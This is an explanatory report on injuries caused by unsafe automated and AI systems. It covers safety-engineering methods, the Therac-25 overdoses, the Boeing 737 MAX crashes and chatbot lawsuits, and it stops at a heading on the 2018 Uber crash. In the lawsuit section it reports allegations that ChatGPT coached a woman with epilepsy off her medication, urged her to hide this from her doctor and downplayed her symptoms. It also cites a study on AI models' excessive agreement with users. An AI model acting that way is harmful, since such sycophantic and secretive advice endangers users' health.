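# Injuries from unsafe AI systems: cases, engineering lessons and costs

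## What counts as an AI injury, and how engineers analyse safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have injured and killed people, most visibly on the road. In 2018 a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman who was crossing a street in Arizona. People have also died in crashes while Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, was active. Surgical patients allege that a navigation device misled their doctors after its maker added machine learning to it, and several families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of their children. Courts dealt with injuries from automated machines long before today's AI. In the early 1980s a Michigan jury awarded $10 million over the death of a car-factory worker killed by a malfunctioning robot, according to Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026). The overdoses from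 the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in the 1980s and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 involved conventional software with no machine learning. This report includes them because engineers learned from accidents like these what to look for in a dangerous program.

Injury here means bodily or serious psychological harm to a person, including death. A psychotic episode would count as an injury, but an upsetting evening with a chatbot would not. Claims of psychological harm are already in dispute in the courts. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which allege the death of a 15-year-old and damage to users' mental health. AI systems also cost people money, lead police to arrest the wrong person after a mistaken face match, and discriminate against job applicants and borrowers.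 Injury here does not include these harms, which can ruin a life but require different evidence and mostly fall under different law.

### From fault to injury

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, failures and hazards, which people often confuse in ordinary speech. A fault is a flaw in a component or design, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line of code. A failure occurs when a component stops performing its intended function. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to injury if the surrounding conditions are unfavourable.

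A car with a cracked joint in its brake controller may run normally for months until vibration opens the crack. The controller then stops responding to the pedal, which is the failure. The car is now travelling at speed without brakes, which is the hazard. On an empty road it may coast to a halt without hurting anyone, but if a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead, the same hazard ends in an injury.

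In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2016) argues that the basic techniques of safety engineering come from a simpler, analogue world and have changed very little since. She objects partly to the chain just described, because it suggests that an accident has to start with something breaking. She therefore defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case conditions, whether or not anything has failed. The definition excludes states that the system must enter to do its job. Any aircraft in flight could crash, but air traffic control has to let aircraft fly, so the hazard there is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. By the same logic, the hazard for a car is closing on a pedestrian without room to stop, rather than simply moving.

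Her clearest example of an accident without a failure is the crash of the Mars Polar Lander, which hurt nobody. As the spacecraft descended towards the planet, its landing legs deployed and produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but nobody had thought through how they would interact.

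A system can be reliable without being safe. Reliability is the probability that a component or system does what its specification says for a given time, while safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of injury. Imagine a train whose doors must open only when the train is standing at a platform, and a door controller that obeys this rule for twenty years without error. Then a fire breaks out in a carriage between stations, the doors stay shut as specified, and passengers suffocate. Better wiring or code would not have saved them, because the mistake was in the rule. Leveson uses train doors to make the related point that safety requirements can conflict, because the doors must stay closed away from platforms but must open anywhere in an emergency.

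A system can also be safe and unreliable. A factory press that stops at every doubtful sensor reading will exasperate its owner and spare its operator's hands. (Stopping is not always the safe choice. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway has created a new hazard.)

Leveson concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Some engineers think this proves less than it seems to. A contributor to *Relationship of reliability and safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, pointed out that a single counterexample is enough to rebut a claim about all possible systems. The objection is fair, and unreliable brakes are plainly dangerous. Data on software support her view better. Leveson cites a study by Lutz of 387 errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from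 gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system, not from faulty coding of correct requirements. Two spacecraft are a narrow sample, but Leveson reports the same pattern in nearly all the serious accidents involving software over the two decades before she wrote.

### Failure modes, fault trees and shared causes

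Many standard methods of safety analysis were developed in chemical plants and oil refineries. Thomas (2017) explained in a Gresham College lecture that these plants were once fairly simple and their usual problems were corroded pipes or sticking valves, so their safety depended on the reliability of their parts.

Failure mode and effects analysis suits that world well. An engineer lists every component, every way each one can fail, and what each failure would do to the rest of the machine. The results go into a table, usually ranked by severity and likelihood. For a laser rangefinder on a car, the entries might include going dead, reporting an object that does not exist, and repeating an old distance reading as new. The last could well be the worst, because the computer gets no sign that anything is wrong. NASA relied on this method for years because it had been put off numerical risk analysis.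 According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation had produced an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and the agency avoided numerical analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The method's weakness is that it examines parts one at a time and covers only failures, so it would have found little wrong with the Mars lander's legs.

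A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the event to avoid, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and works down through its possible causes. This event is called the top event. An OR gate joins causes that would each be enough, such as the car failing to detect the pedestrian or the brakes failing to respond. An AND gate joins events that must happen together. For example, the car fails to detect the pedestrian only if both the camera and the radar miss her. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the technique for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, after the accident at Three Mile Island had pushed the nuclear industry towards numerical risk assessment. A finished tree yields minimal cut sets, which PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview*, a software manual, describes as the smallest sets of events that together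 cause the top event. A set with only one event is a single point of failure. Given a probability for each basic event, the analyst can estimate the probability of the top event by, roughly, adding at the OR gates and multiplying at the AND gates.

The multiplication is where a good deal of false comfort gets in. Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors, and each fails with probability 1 in 10,000 in any hour of driving. The car goes blind only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability is

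1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000 per hour.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from something that disables both at once. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, another software manual, lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and poor maintenance among the typical culprits. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure, and write the shared fraction as β. With *p* for one sensor's hourly failure probability, the chance of losing both is approximately

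β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005,

or about 1 in 200,000 per hour. That is some 500 times worse than the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the shared term. For a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, the independent figure means one blinded car in roughly seven years. The corrected figure means one every five days.

A third identical sensor hardly helps. If the failures were independent, it would reduce the probability to one in a trillion, but in this simple model the shared cause disables every sensor, so the probability stays at about 1 in 200,000. Reducing β does help, for example by pairing a camera with a radar, because low sun blinds the camera but not the radar. The 5% is only an illustration. Real values are hard to measure, and under IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, engineers estimate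 β by scoring a checklist about design and operation.

Shared causes can be decisions as well as physical faults. When the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India released toxic gas in December 1984, killing at least 2,000 people by conservative estimates, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation. An analyst who treated these outages as independent and multiplied their probabilities would have dismissed the combination as too unlikely to consider. Leveson traces the outages to engineering and management decisions that had common roots. Analysts using her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, look for unsafe control of the whole system instead of broken parts.

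### Why learned software strains these methods

Car makers work to ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related systems. They rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the standard also requires makers to specify software safety requirements in writing, then verify and test the software.

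This assumes that somebody can write the requirements. A valve's requirements fit in a sentence, but nobody can state, in terms of pixel brightness, what every pedestrian looks like in every light. Machine learning developers instead collect labelled examples and adjust the numbers in a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula, until its outputs match the labels. The examples are a poor substitute for a specification. Leveson, using a strict test from Jaffe, calls requirements complete if they distinguish the desired behaviour of the software from that of any undesired program. A set of examples cannot do this, because countless different networks give the same outputs for all the training images and different outputs for the next one. Requirements for chatbots are even harder to write, because two doctors may differ over the best reply to a frightened user, and the best reply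 depends on everything the user has typed so far.

The missing specification also makes the older vocabulary hard to apply. A failure is a departure from a requirement, and Leveson observes that there can be no failure without a stated or assumed requirement. An analyst listing the failure modes of a pedestrian-detection network can write "misses a pedestrian" but can say little about when or why that happens.

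Inputs unlike the training data cause another problem. A program with explicit rules can reject inputs its rules do not cover, but a neural network usually produces an answer for any input, and that answer can look as confident for an overturned lorry that fills the lane as for an ordinary car. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) identifies this unpredictability on novel inputs as a central concern of ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles. The unpredictability also makes fault tree calculations less reliable. A valve's failure rate reflects wear and carries over reasonably well from one plant to another, but a network's error rate depends on the mix of inputs, so it can change when a car moves from a desert city to a snowy one, even if no part has worn. Two networks trained on the same images may share the same blind spots, which makes β large and, worse, unknown. Every car in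 a fleet may also run the same network, so one weakness can appear in thousands of vehicles on the same day.

Updates add a third difficulty. Programmers can often trace which functions depend on a line of conventional code when they change it. Retraining a network changes many of its numbers at once, and a version that does better on average may do worse on some kinds of scene. Test results strictly apply only to the version that engineers tested. Miles driven without a crash are useful evidence about a car, but deaths are so rare that it takes a very long time to accumulate enough miles, and the software changes in the meantime.

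ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attributes to "correct but inadequate function". It would cover the reliable train doors if they were on a car. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. A maker first decides which parts of the vehicle ISO 26262 still governs, then gives the AI system its own safety requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this division to software that estimates a battery's charge. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the AI requirements should draw on a definition of the possible inputs, on safety properties specific to AI, and on "functional insufficiencies identified during operation". The last item means that some requirements will be discovered only once the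 product is on the road, among people who did not volunteer to test it. For driverless products, UL 4600 calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

None of these documents supplies the missing specification, but they usefully require a maker to state its assumptions and watch for cases where they fail. They apply to vehicles, so none of them covers a chatbot that answers medical questions.

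### Investigators, courts and allegations

After an injury, claims about its cause come from people with different duties and different access to the evidence. The strongest claims usually come from investigators, such as an accident board that has examined the wreckage and computer logs, or a medical examiner who has examined the body. Even these can be incomplete, which can delay a fix. In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 people. Aircraft of the same type had been in earlier incidents, and a service bulletin already described a modification to their flight control computers. Leveson writes that the bulletin recommended the change rather than requiring it because nobody had labelled the computer problem a "cause" of those incidents. The airline had put off the modification until the computers next needed repair.

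A court, by contrast, decides who must pay. A civil jury in the United States hears the evidence the two sides choose to present and generally decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. In August 2025 a Miami jury returned a $329 million verdict over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Legal 500. Such a verdict carries weight as a judgment on responsibility, but much less as an engineering analysis.

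The litigation over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows the difference between assigning blame and preventing accidents. A pilot who wanted a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer, as his chart suggested. The computer matched "R" to Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains, and 159 people died. Leveson lists seven explanations for that keystroke, including haste in the cockpit, a chart that did not match the database, poor training, and the lack of a world standard for such databases. The jury assigned 75% of the responsibility to the airline, 17% to Jeppesen, which supplied the navigation data, and 8% to Honeywell. Leveson regards the percentages as arbitrary and useless for preventing the next crash, but credits the jurors with refusing to blame the pilots alone.

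An allegation is a claim that has not yet been tested, though it may be entirely true. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death that February. Arab48's *وفاة شابة بعد نصائح طبية من "تشات جي بي تي" تدفع عائلتها* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports their allegations that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug in about 25 days, encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctor and explained away her symptoms. The medical examiner attributed the death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which doesn't establish whether ChatGPT contributed. Chat records could show what ChatGPT wrote, but whether she would have cut the dose without it, and whether the lower dose killed her, are separate questions. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that she had used an older version,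 no longer available, and that newer ones are better at recognising when a user needs urgent care. Such updates make allegations harder to test, because nobody outside the company can easily put the same questions to the old model.

Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a March 2026 study in Science in which 11 AI models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than people did. This tendency to agree makes the family's account more plausible, but as Business Standard notes, it does not prove what caused Wan's death. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the earlier case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Other families' claims against OpenAI over deaths were before a San Francisco court in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), and the company's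 legal responsibility was still undecided.

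## Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Neither the Therac-25 nor the 737 MAX used machine learning. Programmers wrote the rules in both by hand, so investigators could trace an injury to particular lines of code or a design decision. Engineers still study the two cases because outsiders reconstructed them in such detail. Accident investigators in Indonesia, Ethiopia and the United States investigated the MAX crashes, as did a committee of the US Congress. The Therac-25 had no official investigation, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* by two academics, Leveson and Turner (1993), who pieced the events together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had to infer most of what they wrote about the maker's software practices from its correspondence.

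### The hazard inside the Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed 11 Therac-25 machines in American and Canadian clinics. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive radiation overdoses. Two died of the overdose, and a third, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to the overdose.

The Therac-25 treated tumours with a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the electrons to a safe concentration and they went straight into the patient. For deeper ones, the machine fired the electrons at a target to make X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much that the X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as the electron mode. A turntable rotated the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. A third turntable position held only a mirror,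 which was used with a lamp to line up the patient while the beam was off. The hazard was that the strong beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position, even if no part had broken.

AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French partner. Both were based on designs that clinics had already used without a computer. The companies added a computer for convenience and kept the hardware interlocks, which prevent a dangerous action unless set conditions hold. On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits monitored the beam and kept it from switching on if the scanning was wrong. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and decided not to duplicate all the old hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code.

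In March 1983 AECL drew up a fault tree for the Therac-25. It left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, even though the machine's safety now depended mostly on software. The tree gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, and 4 in a billion that it would select the wrong mode. Judging from the stated assumptions, these figures covered only hardware faults in the computer, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for either.

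### Eight seconds at the keyboard

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler prepared a man for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. She pressed return through the remaining fields, and the screen showed "beam ready". When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

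An experienced typist could make this correction in under eight seconds, and the program could not cope with that. Leveson and Turner explain the sequence from a description that AECL gave the regulator:

1. The operator enters "x" and reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard routine sets a flag meaning that the prescription is complete.
2. The set-up routine loads the beam settings for X-rays and starts to adjust a series of bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
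3. During the first delay for the magnets, the program watches for edits. It then clears the variable that controls this watch, and ignores edits during the remaining delays.
4. The operator moves up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line before the eight seconds are over.
5. Another routine, which runs at the same time, reads the new mode and turns the turntable to the electron position.
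6. The set-up routine finishes with the magnets, finds the completion flag still set and moves on. The beam settings are still those for X-rays.

The Therac-25's program apparently never compared the beam settings with the position of the turntable. The error was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of two concurrent tasks finished first, and it occurred only when the operator typed quickly.

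The screen showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, because the instruments that measured the dose had saturated and read far too low. This gave her no reason for alarm, and she pressed "P" to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor did not work, so she could not tell that the man had felt a jolt and was getting off the table. The second pulse hit him as he got up, and he died five months later. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across.

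Pressing "P" was a reasonable habit. A therapist at another clinic said the machine had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had heard of "so many safety mechanisms" in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face. The patient died on 1 May. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the fault. He succeeded after Hager told him he had to type quickly, and the company then measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

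As a temporary remedy, AECL wrote to clinics asking them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and hold its contacts open with electrical tape. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, rejected the letter because it did not describe the defect or the hazard.

The older Therac-20 contained the same programming error that killed two people in Texas, but it had protective circuits that the Therac-25 lacked. At the University of Chicago, which used a Therac-20 for teaching, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he found that certain unusual ways of editing the screen caused this. Students had been triggering the error for as long as the university had owned the machine, and the circuits had stopped the beam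 every time.

### The check that disappeared on every 256th pass

AECL was still working on the corrections when a different error injured a patient at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state on 17 January 1987. The operator had rotated the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have brought the treatment equipment back into place, but the mirror was still in the way when he switched on the beam.

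A set-up routine repeated several hundred times while it waited for everything to be ready, adding one to a variable on each pass. Another part of the program checked the turntable's position only if that variable was not zero. The variable occupied a single byte, which can hold no number above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. Leveson and Turner report that the operator gave the "set" command just as the variable rolled over. The patient, who died in April, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86.

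AECL corrected the error by making the program set the variable to a fixed non-zero value on each pass. The fault was easy to repair but hard to find, because if the command falls on a random pass, someone who tries it 50 times has about a four in five chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ed Miller of the FDA concluded from both errors that testing was unlikely to reveal every fault that depended on an operator acting at a precise instant. The machines, he wrote, had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident. Designers therefore had to prevent a failure from becoming a catastrophe.

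In February 1987 the FDA told AECL that correcting the software was not enough and that the turntable needed a hardware interlock. Clinics in the United States and Canada were advised to stop routine treatment with the machine until August. By then, AECL's plan included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, regardless of the software, and an independent sensor for the turntable.

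### How AECL answered the first reports

Several people had asked for such a sensor in 1985. The first known victim was a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, who told the technician on 3 June of that year that the machine had burned her. The technician said this was impossible. Tim Still, the clinic's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and the engineers called back three days later to say it could not. The woman lost her breast and the use of her arm. AECL later told the FDA that nobody had reported the incident to it before March 1986, though Still had asked "some rather odd questions". Leveson and Turner note that the woman had sued in November 1985, so at least some of AECL's administrators must have known about the incident.

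Seven weeks after the Marietta accident, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped repeatedly during one treatment while displaying "no dose". An AECL technician later estimated the actual dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The company could not reproduce the fault and suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position. It redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But it admitted in its report to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. The Canadian radiation authority and a consultant for the clinic both recommended an independent check on the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time.

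The claimed improvement misled the hospital in Yakima, where another patient had developed a striped burn on her hip in December 1985, about a year before the accident with the counter. The staff considered chemotherapy as a cause and even X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wiring with the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they had not suspected an overdose because AECL had just made the machine so much safer. AECL replied in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. After the first Tyler accident a month later, Hager says, the company told him that it knew of no overexposures. Its engineers suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm looked for one and found none, so the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the second Tyler patient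 came in.

### What MCAS did

Leveson and Turner observe that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual among software-related accidents because they involved coding errors. The 737 MAX crashes fit the more common pattern of mistaken requirements, since the software did what Boeing had specified.

The MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first version on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). It had larger engines than its predecessor. During early design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes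 and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the original version of MCAS worked. MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. In a real approach to a stall, the reading would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would return the stabiliser to its earlier position. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and moved the stabiliser again.

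The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. The design relied on the reading falling as MCAS lowered the nose, which did not happen when the sensor was faulty. MCAS would push the nose down, the pilot would correct, and five seconds later MCAS would push it down again.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the crew fully retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, but MCAS activated again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly reversed. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

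On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. After MCAS pushed the nose down a second time, the crew discussed the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the flight data indicate that they used them. This was the prescribed remedy, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact there were two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the motor was connected again. MCAS activated five seconds later. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two 737 MAX crashes to 346.

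Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, criticised the dependence on a single sensor and traced the false reading to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, also blamed MCAS, but the NTSB objected that it paid too little attention to the crew's actions. The two positions are compatible, because a design that needs a quick and correct response from the crew performs worst when the crew struggles.

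### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. In its safety assessment, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it immediately, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

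Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots felt the heavier controls and saw the trim wheel turn, but the test left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts reported that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. A crew in that position must work out which of several possible emergencies it faces, and pilots should lower the nose in response to a stall warning but raise it to counter MCAS. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) quoted Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, as saying that this scenario "never got evaluated in the simulator". Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the pilots' union at American Airlines, told the paper that pilots did not know about the system.

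On an earlier flight of the same Lion Air aircraft, a different crew met the same false reading, countered several pushes and noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew reached their destination, which showed that an ordinary crew could solve the problem. However, they took longer than Boeing had allowed for in its assessment, which assumed an immediate response.

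### One failure in a billion flight hours

How much this mattered depended on a rating. Aviation engineers classify each failure condition by its worst effect and then set a limit on how often it may happen. A catastrophic condition, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived the figure from experience. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of which came from failures in aircraft systems. Assuming that an aircraft has around 100 potentially catastrophic conditions, the allowance for each is

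1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

Nobody can show by flying that a system fails at most once per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 333 years to accumulate a billion hours. Even a billion hours without a failure would prove little, because a system that fails twice as often as the target would still have about a one in seven chance of flying that long without failing.

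Designers therefore have to calculate this rate from component failure rates that they can check. Ordinary testing and service records can show whether a unit fails only once in 32,000 hours. If the aircraft is lost only when two such units fail in the same hour, the combined rate is about one in a billion, provided that no common cause disables both. Because these estimates can be wrong, the rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it seems. Software has no wear-out rate to measure, so the industry controls how it is developed instead. Under its guidance, DO-178C, development must be more rigorous when the possible consequences of failure are worse. At the highest level, developers must trace the code to written requirements, have independent reviewers examine it and run tests that exercise every decision in the program.

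Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used a calculated probability to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify. The programme had not lost a submarine in 54 years, whereas the Navy had previously lost one every three years on average. Her criticism of calculated probabilities is convincing for the Therac-25 but weaker for airliners, which have become extremely safe under the billion-hour target. However, the ban on single catastrophic failures may have contributed more to that safety than the probability calculations.

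In this scheme, the severity rating determines the safety requirements. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, meaning it might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. The usual limit for a major condition is about one in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times more lenient than the limit for a catastrophic one. The rule against single catastrophic failures doesn't apply to major conditions either, so the rating made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor.

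Boeing originally meant MCAS to work only at high speed, then extended it to low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The maximum movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The NTSB found that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the March 2016 revision, and that Boeing concluded that the hazard rating need not change. However, the assessment still assumed that pilots would respond immediately, and the simulator tests still left out the false sensor reading that would cause the problem.

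### Delegated certification and the criminal case

The FAA approved this analysis. Manufacturers normally carry out their own safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. Because the FAA does not have enough engineers to check every detail of an airliner, the law also allows it to delegate approval by authorising a manufacturer's employees to examine and approve designs on its behalf. Boeing still pays these employees' salaries and decides on their promotions.

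JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five main factors from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure: faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, "conflicted representation", Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight, and pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, which led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, quotes the committee's view that no single technical mistake or mismanaged event explained the crashes.

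Delegation has a practical defence, since the people who designed a system usually understand it best. Government engineers with no conflict of interest could well have accepted the "major" rating too, because the assumption that pilots would react quickly came from the FAA's own guidance. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the employees who do the delegated work.

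The criminal case concerned what Boeing had told the FAA, and it ended without the company being convicted. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer prosecution in a $2.5 billion settlement, most of which went to airlines. A jury acquitted Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot, in March 2022. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas rejected the plea deal. The department then negotiated a new settlement and asked to drop the charge, and the judge granted the request in November 2025 over the objections of many of the victims' families.

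### Four lessons that can be tested

If a single software error can injure someone, an independent barrier will prevent injuries that further debugging would not. An engineer can test the barrier by deliberately introducing an error and checking whether it still holds, a test the Chicago students ran by accident. Makers tend to see such barriers as unnecessary. When a clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock to a Therac-25, AECL called it redundant. The cut-out switches on the MAX were independent of MCAS but inadequate, because a pilot had to diagnose the problem before using them and they did not restore the trim. The version of MCAS that returned to service in late 2020 compares both sensors and does not repeatedly push the nose down.

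A hazard analysis has to be redone when the design changes. When the Therac-25 dropped the hardware interlocks used in earlier machines, its software took over their safety role, even where the code stayed the same. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, the system's earlier hazard rating became doubtful. An auditor could list every change that gave software more authority and check whether engineers had re-examined what could cause the hazard, including faulty sensors, and not just its final effect. If a company makes hundreds of such changes without ever revising a rating, its analysis probably isn't working.

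Assumptions about how people will react can be tested experimentally. Boeing could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, given them a false sensor reading without warning, and timed their response. "Crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would," the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that it examine the combined effect of all the alerts and develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already recommended better methods in 2002. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, adding a description of the symptoms and an instruction to leave the cut-out switches off. The crew was still the main defence, and the second crash came four months later.

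It is harder to prove that companies should investigate the first report, because many first reports don't involve a real fault and an investigator may not find one that exists. In Marietta the printout of treatment data was switched off, so there was little to examine. But Hager and his operator, with far fewer resources than AECL, found the editing error within days once they took the patient's account seriously. Regulators could measure how often incidents that makers call impossible are later confirmed, though they would need much better data than the FDA had then. A congressional audit found that the FDA received reports of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Companies also have to install the resulting fixes on machines already in use. When the Yakima overdose happened in January 1987, nine months after the Tyler accidents, AECL had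 not yet installed the changes it planned in response to Tyler. An AECL manager told the FDA that those changes would have prevented the overdose.

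## Driverless test cars: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Uber and Cruise both used machine learning to help recognise people and predict where they would go. But the decisions that mattered most in each company's worst crash were about which data to discard, when to brake, and whether to move a car that has just hit somebody. These were conventional software design decisions, of the kind the Therac-25's programmer also made.

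### Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe

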